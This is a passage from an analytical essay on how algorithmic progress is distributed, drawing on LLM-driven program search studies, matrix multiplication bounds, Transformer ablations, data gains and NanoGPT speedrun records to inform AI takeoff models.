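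The 80% figure describes what the models wrote, which is shaped by selection and by the models' training, so it is weak evidence about the space of all possible programs. It also depends on the worst algorithm in the run. If nine algorithms produce routes between 7 and 8 km long and a tenth produces one of 20 km, the nine land in the best fifth of the range even if none of them is any good.

Some of the ruggedness may also come from the method. An algorithm looks like a local peak if no linked algorithm is better, but the model might have written a better one on its next attempt. The graphs have so few links that it is hard to tell a real peak from an algorithm whose better neighbors were never generated. On the route-planning task used to compare models, the average number of links per algorithm ranged from 2.2 for DeepSeek-Chat to 4.8 for Qwen-Turbo. A plain family tree, with one parent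 per algorithm, averages just under two.

Van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran into a related problem in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate optimization algorithms and recorded how each one searched, such as how widely it explored and how long it went without improving. They then grouped algorithms with similar behaviour by dividing the behaviour space into cells. When the cells were small, separate runs hardly ever shared one. With cells ten times as wide, most runs joined into one large network. So whether independent searches seem to find the same region depends partly on cell size.

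### The searcher defines the neighbourhood

Unlike a grid, a set of programs has no built-in neighbours. *Software Entropy* (2026), a paper on software testing, uses the editing method to define the graph, linking two programs if a single edit turns one into the other. A different editing method gives the same programs different neighbours, and so different peaks.

After studying which random edits had worked, Harrand and colleagues designed three kinds of edit: adding a method call, replacing a data structure with a compatible one, and reversing a loop. On the same programs and tests, the share of working variants rose from 24% to between 58% and 73%, depending on the edit.

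A language model changes the neighbourhood much more. Suppose an improvement requires three specific edits, and the program is broken until all three are in place. If each edit is one of 1,000 possibilities, a random searcher making three edits at once finds the right set about six times in a billion. A model trained on examples of the technique might write the whole change in one of its first 20 attempts. Two programs separated by a wide valley for the random searcher can therefore be neighbours for the model. But a model may never propose an odd-looking change that a random editor would eventually make. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) says that the model implicitly restricts the search to programs that are plausible given its training.

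The restriction can be severe. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to change a small program over 300 steps, each time starting from the previous result. The researchers accepted every valid program, so the search did not favour better ones. They counted distinct programs and distinct structures, meaning programs that still differ when details such as "left" and "right" are ignored. The first four rows below are averages over 30 runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The last row is for a conventional method that replaces random parts of the program.

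| Instruction or method | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Make "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Slightly" restructure the program | 44 | 16 |
| Apply "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement | about 270 | about 143 |

Across 50 differently worded instructions, the typical run visited about 10 structures, and many runs ended up alternating between the same few programs. The counts also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced as many as 301 programs and 225 structures, more than the random method.

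If 300 attempts amount to only 10 independent ones, the typical best draw from a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 falls from about 45 to 4.6. This overstates the loss, because programs with the same structure can still differ in quality. Gurkan and colleagues also used only one small language, for steering an agent around a grid, and did not measure how the programs behaved. Selection might also lead a model to produce programs unlike the ones it usually writes.

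With selection, staying close to known programs can even be an advantage. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same starting candidates on each of eight tasks and collected 72,000 candidates. Two models that did about equally well on a task without search could get very different results after 30 rounds of it. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated their search on one region. Weaker models wandered, making occasional large gains followed by long periods without improvement. Producing more unusual candidates did not by itself predict success. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a strong model's proposals with those of a model that was worse at refining candidates, results on a routing task and a packing task got steadily worse.

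From the same starting point and under the same scoring rule, one model can produce many small gains and another a few large ones. This is the difference between a value distribution and an improvement distribution, measured on real tasks. However, most of the models in the study were from 2024, and each ran only twice per task.

The search procedure around the model also matters. Van Stein and colleagues compared six setups, all with o4-mini. The best one alternated between prompting for a simpler version of the current algorithm and prompting for an entirely new one, and always kept the better of the old and new algorithms. A setup that used the same two prompts but didn't always keep the better algorithm did worse, because it sometimes lost good ones. This fits Harris's result that progress depends on being able to keep what works. The ranking is tentative because each setup was run only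 five times.

Results also depend heavily on luck. FunSearch, an early Google DeepMind system in which a language model evolved short programs, became known for finding an unusually large cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent runs found it. At that rate, a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding it. niplav did only one run on each grid, so those results could be just as unrepresentative.

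Better-informed proposals may reduce the number of attempts needed. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that predicts why a change should help before trying it, then studies which cases failed. It reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model, whereas FunSearch tried 2,000,000 programs for one of its results. The problems were different, so the thousandfold gap is only a rough hint of how much better proposals help.

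In a takeoff model, self-improvement should therefore change the distances between programs. In niplav's simulation, a smarter searcher can search farther, but these distances stay fixed. A more realistic version would give each searcher its own probabilities of proposing each new program from each old one, somewhat like the design probabilities in Harris's tree, and recompute them whenever the searcher improved. Programs that were once far apart could then become neighbours after the searcher improved.

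### Small spaces, chosen by people

Enumeration is practical only when testing each candidate takes little compute. Ying and colleagues spent about two TPU-hours on each design. If each had needed 2,000 TPU-hours, which is still very little compared with training a leading language model, the table would have taken 100,000 TPU-years.

Tests that use little compute may also favor programs that don't work elsewhere. Real and colleagues compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to at most 256 during the search. Their best algorithm still beat the hand-designed network on the full images, with 84.1% correct against 82.2%, but they had to retune its constants first. Some evolved programs also contained expressions that happened to give a good value on the search tasks and would not have worked on others. Finding these expressions took slow manual work.

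The people who design a search space also decide what it leaves out. Programs in AutoML-Zero handle one example at a time and cannot contain loops, so no search of that space could have found techniques that compare several examples at once. Many searches with language models change only one short function inside a fixed program. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) argues that this is too narrow for larger changes, such as restructuring the objective that an algorithm optimizes. If large jumps in performance mostly come from such changes, these experiments would miss most of them.

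Selection may affect the software studies in another way. The programs they tested had survived years of maintenance, and Schulte and colleagues suspect that this history made the programs more tolerant of edits, so new research code might break more easily.

These spaces also lack the feedback that drives a takeoff. A better rule for packing bins, for example, doesn't help a language model write the next rule. The measurements of language-model searches also go out of date. The graphs that Liu and colleagues drew describe models several generations behind the current ones, and a newer model would link the same algorithms differently. Ying and colleagues' table doesn't have this problem, because the accuracy of a small network doesn't depend on the searcher.

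## How past algorithmic gains were distributed

The searches in the previous section ran on small tasks, and most lasted no more than a few days. The history of algorithms covers decades of work by thousands of people, so it comes closer to what a takeoff model has to represent. It records an improvement distribution rather than the value distribution, and it can show whether progress came from many small gains, as Hanson expects of innovation in general, or from a few large ones.

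### Classical algorithms

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson compiled the history of 113 algorithm families in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family is a set of algorithms for the same problem, such as sorting. About half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved enormously. The share of families that had improved at least as fast as computer hardware was 30% for problems with a million items and 43% for problems with a billion.

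The share rises with problem size because many improvements slow the growth in the number of steps. A sorting algorithm that takes n log₂ n steps instead of n² saves a factor of 100 on a thousand items and a factor of 50,000 on a million, so even for a task as simple as sorting, the gain can't be given as a single number.

### Matrix multiplication

The school method for multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix takes about n^2.807 operations. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this requires 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

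Later work lowered the exponent further. The savings below follow from the exponents alone and ignore constant factors.

| Period | Exponent | Share of the total fall | Saving at 1,024 rows | Saving at a million rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 (Strassen) | 3 to 2.807 | 26% | 3.8 | 14 |
| 1969–1987 | 2.807 to 2.376 | 58% | 20 | 390 |
| 1987–2024 | 2.376 to 2.371 | 0.6% | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| October 2026 | 2.371 to 2.25 | 16% | 2.3 | 5.3 |

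Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) quotes the computer scientist François Le Gall, who called the gains since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent can be brought arbitrarily close to 9/4. In November, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent.

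Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the November proof works by contradiction. It starts with networks that sort a list and check it for repeats. If the exponent were below 9/4, many such networks could be compressed into one, repeatedly, until the compressed network was smaller than any network that can do the job. The result holds for every number system with the four arithmetic operations, and OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

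In 2024, the trend would have suggested that the exponent was nearly as low as it could go, though many experts expected the opposite. Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers frequently conjectured an exponent of 2, the lowest possible value, since the answer alone contains n² numbers. Both guesses were wrong, and the October result lowered the exponent 29 times as much as the previous 37 years of work. A long plateau can therefore mean that researchers are stuck rather than that there are no better algorithms left to find.

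Matrix multiplication isn't typical, though. According to Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, so many of the attempts probably led nowhere. Zvi also quotes a summary saying nobody had yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

The known optimum also applies only to the exponent. Strassen's method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. OpenAI's November paper gives a general lower bound of half of n^(9/4), which at this size rules out only methods with fewer than 12 multiplications. If a modeller measures quality by speed on small matrices, the search is therefore unfinished, even though the best exponent is known.

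The discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N samples into its frequencies, shows a different pattern. One early discovery captured nearly all of the available gain. The direct method takes about N² operations and the classic fast method takes about N log N, which is 50,000 times fewer for a million samples. OpenAI has now proved a lower bound proportional to N√(log N). Ignoring constants, that leaves room for a further reduction by a factor of at most about 4.5 at that size.

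### The estimate of 22,000

AI researchers usually measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance. A new training method that reaches the old result with a third of the compute has a gain of 3.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This total doesn't show how large the individual improvements were, since it could come from 55 improvements of 20% each or from four 12-fold improvements.

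The method also has a bias. Researchers may use more compute on algorithms that already work well. Compute and algorithm quality then rise together, so a statistical fit can't cleanly separate their effects. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older or alternative one and measuring how much more compute the network needed to reach the same prediction error.

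| Component | What it does | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization | Keeps values inside the network stable | After each block to before it | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Adjusts the parameters | Plain gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Represents word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Adds a non-linear step | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
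| Type of normalization | As above | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments | Among three common schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes reaches a factor of 2, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. The gains of the components that separate a 2017-style Transformer from the modern one multiply to 3.55, but the measured difference between the two networks is only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they started from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9.

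The file format and file reader from the NK example show how this can happen. If an experimenter takes the new pair and reverts either part alone, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.25, so they credit each part with a 3.4-fold improvement. Multiplying the two factors gives an 11.6-fold improvement, but the new pair's score is only 1.3 times the old pair's 0.65.

The two shortfalls are mostly the same one, since the step from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer is about a factor of six in both calculations. Nearly all the overlap is among the later components, and its size is uncertain. Curves fitted across many model sizes give a gain of 1.33 for these components, but individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

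Either way, a gain of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues add estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters at a time. These bring the total gain to about 76.

### A gain that grows with compute

To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and fitted a curve to the results of each type:

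prediction error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

C is the compute, 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, and α measures how fast the remaining error falls. The measured α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Suppose the LSTM uses compute C and the Transformer reaches the same error with less. Setting the two errors equal shows that the gain is proportional to

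C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28.

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. On the fitted curves, the advantage is 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one. The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement because its compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute is in use. The two Transformers have almost the same α, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later components as having a constant gain. The small difference in α would still add up to a factor of about 1.6 if compute grew 100,000-fold.

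The other scale-dependent change they identify is a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on size. In 2022, a DeepMind team corrected this with the Chinchilla rule, under which size and data grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for what the correction is worth, which gives these values:

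| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

Someone who tested the new rule at 10¹⁹ operations would have found an improvement of about 1% and might well have dropped it. The formula assumes that developers followed the earlier rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

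Extending all the gains to a typical large training budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

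The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. By this measure, two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress.

### What was measured and what was extrapolated

Gundlach and colleagues ran the ablations and measured the slopes of the curves on networks with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the 352 and the 88% are extrapolations. Training their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times as large.

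Small errors in the slopes have a large effect at that distance. With the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total gain falls to 485 if the difference between the two values of α is 25% smaller, and rises to almost 36,000 if it is 25% larger. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in both cases, so the conclusion that progress was concentrated is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

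The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but nobody has made a similar effort for large LSTMs. Similarly, plain gradient descent long seemed far worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work nearly closed the gap with better settings.

Ho's best reply is that his estimate comes from models at the scales that developers actually used, and the reconstruction is within a factor of 6.5 of it. Better data, better text splitting and many small improvements outside the experiments could account for the difference. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that better data might explain most software progress, and that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes. The figure of 22,000 may be roughly right about how much efficiency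 the largest developers gained but misleading about how many discoveries it took.

Even the number of discoveries depends on how one counts. The Transformer counts as a single change in this reconstruction, but attention, residual connections and layer normalization all appeared in earlier papers. If the components help only when used together, as with the new file format and reader, the historical record will show one large jump.

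### Progress without new algorithms

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year on a growing budget, its efficiency relative to an LSTM on the same budget rises by about 63% a year. But the model is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that measure the company makes no progress.

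This matters for forecasts in which hardware stops growing. According to the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold in 2017. By 2023 the reconstructed total gain was 3,360-fold, which is 44 times higher, or 5.4 doublings. If compute had stayed at its 2017 level, the Chinchilla rule would have added almost nothing, and the later components and mixture of experts would have added about 1.4 doublings, so roughly three quarters of the apparent progress would have disappeared.

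Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate of the returns to research from 3 to 1.7 to allow for this loss. That keeps more than half of the returns, while the reconstruction keeps about a quarter. The comparison is rough, since their estimate also covers work done after the main training run, and researchers on fixed hardware would have looked for different improvements. Still, it suggests that their cut may be too small.

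### Amodei and Byrnes on the size of the steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", which are frequently small (about 1.2), sometimes medium-sized (about 2) and occasionally very large (about 10). He guessed that together they improved efficiency about fourfold a year.

Thirteen factors of 1.2, multiplied together, give slightly more than a factor of 10. If companies find at least 13 small multipliers for every very large one, the small ones contribute more in total. Amodei gives no counts, so his description is consistent with either the small or the very large multipliers contributing more. He also doesn't say whether their gains still multiply when a company uses them together.

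Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks fourfold a year is far too high. He accepts that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction mattered a lot, but puts all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. His rough tally comes to 9, the product of a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller components, and perhaps 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

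Byrnes sets aside several other kinds of work. Some methods let a model handle longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. Better data clearly helps, and methods such as reinforcement learning give models new abilities that don't translate easily into efficiency. A lot of engineering also goes into fitting training to particular hardware. He argues that the gain from this engineering always has a limit, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take up less than one bit.

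He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware work twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more of them, and utilization drops to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then restore utilization to 60%. They could call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips would count the same gain twice.

Amodei's defenders reply that the fourfold rate may be recent. Amodei himself cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate stayed there until 2020 and then rose steadily to fourfold by 2025, the total gain from 2018 to 2025 would be about 330-fold, compared with 16,000-fold at a constant fourfold rate. Byrnes thinks this reading is too generous and that Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. But Amodei has access to unpublished methods, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models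 himself. After readers commented, Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5 to 10.

As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. He splits the 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware-specific work and 8 from better data. Many other sets of factors would also multiply to 600, so this is a weak test. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, has a much more detailed record.

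Byrnes describes two schools of thought about algorithmic progress. One holds that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, apart from rare paradigm changes. The other holds that orders of magnitude in efficiency remain to be gained, through many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. He thinks the history of language models favours the first school, and he expects a sudden takeoff if a new paradigm arrives, because its developers would quickly reach high efficiency. He doesn't consider the analogy with language models strong evidence either way.

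### Data as a source of gains

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) studies the role of data by combining seven published model designs with seven public text collections, each representing a year from 2019 to 2025. It compares the trained models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest collection gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest design gave a gain of 3.7.

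Patel and Han conclude that design and data improvements barely interact, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores (unrelated to the 88% above). In their compute figures, though, the separate gains multiply to 44-fold, while moving from the oldest design and data to the newest of both improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Effects that nearly add up in test scores evidently don't have to multiply in compute. This overlap is better supported than the one among Transformer components, since even the upper end of the error range is only about 20-fold, still well below 44.

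Data gains also depend on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users. Patel and Han suggest that the Pile's variety helps little with questions about ordinary English prose, and they expect it to do better at larger scales because it contains more text. Careful filtering may instead help small networks more than large ones, because a large network may run out of the best pages and have to train on the same ones many times.

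These experiments also weaken the case for treating improvements in design as small. Much of that work made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing training from breaking down as networks grow or by reducing how much memory they need. Such a change may not help at all in a small experiment, even if a large one depends on it. The same objection applies to Byrnes, whose tally relies heavily on small ablations. The gains from methods for long texts don't show up either, because Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Patel and Han on passages of 2,048.

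If most of the gains come from data, they probably consist of many modest improvements in collecting, cleaning and selecting text. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find such improvements simply by training on different data and comparing the results. But the gains from better selection must eventually run out if the stock of text is fixed, and the experiment did not cover text written by AI or by paid experts.

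*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as mostly a period of larger models and more data, but reports signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. Its examples include reinforcement learning, a new attention method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Muon optimizer. A step distribution taken from the earlier period may therefore not fit the later one.

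### A height that depends on compute and context

Most of the toy models so far give each candidate one fixed quality. Suppose instead that a program can include improvement A, improvement B, both or neither. The invented figures below are compute-equivalent gains over the original program.

| Program | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B only | 0.9 | 10 |
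| A and B | 1.2 | 12 |

A hill climber with little compute adopts A and stops, because adding B makes the program worse. Once it has much more compute, adding B improves the program, and the best program contains both. The program then jumps from 1.5 to 12, although nobody has invented anything new. A searcher whose compute never grows stays at 1.5, however many times it tests B.

An NK landscape can represent the rows of this table but not the columns. In niplav's simulation, growing resources multiply every cell by the same factor, so their ranking never changes. The random-draw calculation has the same limitation.

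A landscape closer to the evidence would store each candidate's performance as a function of compute. Each candidate would have to be a complete system, including its data, because the gain from one component depends on the others. When the simulated AI acquired more compute, the model would recalculate the heights before the next search. The searcher would also need a rule for choosing the scale of its tests, because B looks like a mistake in a small experiment, and testing everything at full scale would use up the compute needed for the search.

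## Contests and AI agents as records of search

The history of language models shows which changes worked, but seldom how much effort each one took or how many others failed. Public optimization contests are better documented, and the best documented is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants have competed since May 2024 to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every record-setting run comes with its code. Each run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28, a measure of prediction error, on web text it has not trained on. Contestants may change almost everything else, including the network's design, the optimizer and the low-level code.

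### Seventy-seven records

In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records with the help of a coding agent. By then, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR graded each record by how non-obvious its idea was. Shallow records upgrade a software library or change a setting, and moderate ones adapt a known method in a way that takes expertise. Together, the records in these two grades made training 21 times as fast, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. The main breakthrough was Muon, an optimizer that contestants invented during the speedrun. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, credit it with a 21% cut in training time, and developers have since used it to train models with a trillion parameters.

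A shallow record can depend on a lot of work by other people. One contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated piece of software that had just been released. METR therefore also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported unchanged from papers and libraries gave a speedup of 6.7 times, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

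The curve is steep early on mostly because contestants were catching up with published research. A modeller who fitted a returns curve to the whole contest would count that catching up as very fast discovery. The records since January 2025 are better evidence about search.

### The price of 1%

In July 2026, METR estimated how much labour the later gains took. It looked at the 64 records set from January 2025 to April 2026, which together cut training time by 57%, with no single record cutting it by more than 8%. In interviews, frequent contributors estimated that six of their records took about 142 hours in total. Those six had a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours, which gave 10 hours per 1%. For the six records with both estimates, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the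 model's, so METR scaled the model's overall figure up to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs roughly $2,500.

This cost hardly changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which surprised METR. Growth models usually assume that ideas get harder to find. In the equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho use, the cost of a fixed percentage gain rises as A^β, so if β were 1, the cost would have doubled over this range. A constant cost implies a β of about zero, and therefore far higher returns to research than those estimated for chess programs or AI efficiency. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

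The contributors described two trends that roughly cancel out. Good ideas were becoming scarcer, but their tools and intuitions kept improving. Outside researchers may also have reduced the effort needed by publishing new methods that the contributors could use without having to develop them.

The effort data are too weak to settle the matter. Contributors spend most of their time on ideas that fail, and those ideas leave little trace in the final code. If good ideas were becoming rarer, failures should multiply first, and a model that estimates effort mainly from successful code would miss this. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work and the model estimated about 7. Given METR's error range for the scaling factor, 1.07 to 2.62, each 1% improvement could have taken between 11 and 26 hours. METR also left out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one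 contributor reported over a year. That is about 28 hours for each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that an average record took in the interviews.

### Records in other contests

Other contests show clearer signs of diminishing returns. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 world records in video game speedruns, where players try to finish a game as quickly as possible. The typical improvement was proportional to the record's number in the sequence raised to the power −0.93. By that rule, the 80th record improves the time by about a seventh as much as the 10th. On machine-learning benchmarks the exponent was about −0.57, so improvements shrank more slowly, though no benchmark had more than 13 improvements.

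Gains in the NanoGPT records have shrunk less than this rule predicts. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the size of every record since January 2025. Of the first 74, the earlier half had a median cut of 1.2% and the later half 1.0%, a fall of about a sixth. The average record number roughly doubled between the two halves, so the video game exponent predicts that the gains should have fallen by half, and the benchmark exponent by a third.

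Erdil and Sevilla also tested the idea that records come from independent random draws, as in Kortum's model and the random-draw calculation. If 10% of possible attempts would beat the present record, beating it takes 10 draws on average. Typically, about 5% would beat the new record, so the next one takes about 20. More exactly, the total number of draws grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each new record. If draws come at a constant rate, the time between records should grow by the same factor, but in both video games and machine learning it was constant or grew slowly.

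Producing the speedrun's 77 records by random draws would take around 10³³ attempts. Jones's combinatorial model avoids this by letting the number of draws grow exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla object that a modeller who can freely choose both the distribution and the rate of drawing can fit any sequence of records, so a good fit explains little. The objection applies equally to a takeoff model whose value distribution and feedback rule are chosen to match past progress.

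### Two records that broke the pattern

In the autumn of 2026, small steady gains stopped being a good description of the contest. Brunborg's list divides into three parts:

| Records since January 2025 | Time at the end | Median cut | Largest cut | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 74 | 67.6 seconds | 1.1% | 8.1% | 3.3 |
| The next one | 39.9 seconds | – | 40.9% | 1.7 |
| Brunborg's, October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | – | 83.2% | 6.0 |

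Brunborg's record sped up training more than all the others since January 2025 combined. At METR's rate of 16 hours of labour per 1% improvement, it would correspond to about 2,800 hours, whereas METR estimated about 1,650 hours for the whole contest up to April 2026.

Until then, the computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the H100 chips trained the network. Brunborg uses the ordinary processors to build a table of which tokens (word fragments) follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

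Nobody could have predicted a jump this large from the sizes of the earlier gains. A Pareto tail fitted to the logarithms of the ten largest of the first 74 gains has an index of about 2.1. Under that fit, a gain as large as Brunborg's should occur about once in 50,000 records. Even with an index of 1.5, a much heavier tail, it would occur once in several thousand. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, a gain ten times the recent norm comes about once in 50 improvements, but Brunborg's was more than 150 times the norm. A modeller who fitted a distribution of improvements to the contest's records in the summer of 2026 would have practically ruled out the jump in October.

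The contents of earlier records were a better warning of the 40.9% record than their sizes were. In January 2026, a contestant added a table indexed by pairs of neighbouring tokens and cut the time by 5.3%, the third-largest gain of the 74. The 40.9% record included a much larger table for longer sequences, among several other changes. The two tables look like the stepping stones that Real and colleagues describe, and a searcher who asked which recent ideas could be extended might have followed them. The contest had also looked finished before. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth.

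It is less clear how much Brunborg's record improves language models. On passages that appear only a few times in the collection, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, a network without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, and the record-setting one has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. But the contest measures only average loss, so a network with a loss of 0.3 on a tenth of the tokens can average 3.61 on the rest and still reach 3.28. That network predicts the rest of the text worse than one with a loss of 3.28 throughout. The sixfold speed-up counts under the contest's rules, but it may not be a sixfold gain in the quality that matters for a takeoff model.

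### Agents on the optimizer track

The newest large test of AI agents is *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect. It uses a variant of the contest called the optimizer track, in which contestants may change only the optimizer, training schedule, starting values and some settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600.

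Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days and 811 experiments, which covered 82% of the distance from the baseline to the human record. The table shows the best runs of six of the models, with rates calculated from the published results.

| Model | Final record | Length of run (days) | Steps removed on day 1 | Steps removed per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
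| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,232 | 3.7 | 50 | 3 |

The apple-picking model predicts fast early gains followed by a plateau, because an agent soon runs out of improvements within its reach. All six AI models in the table slowed down after the first day, which supports the first half of the prediction. Qwen3.8 Max, which is not in the table, sped up, removing 65 steps on the first day and 105 in the next 0.9 days.

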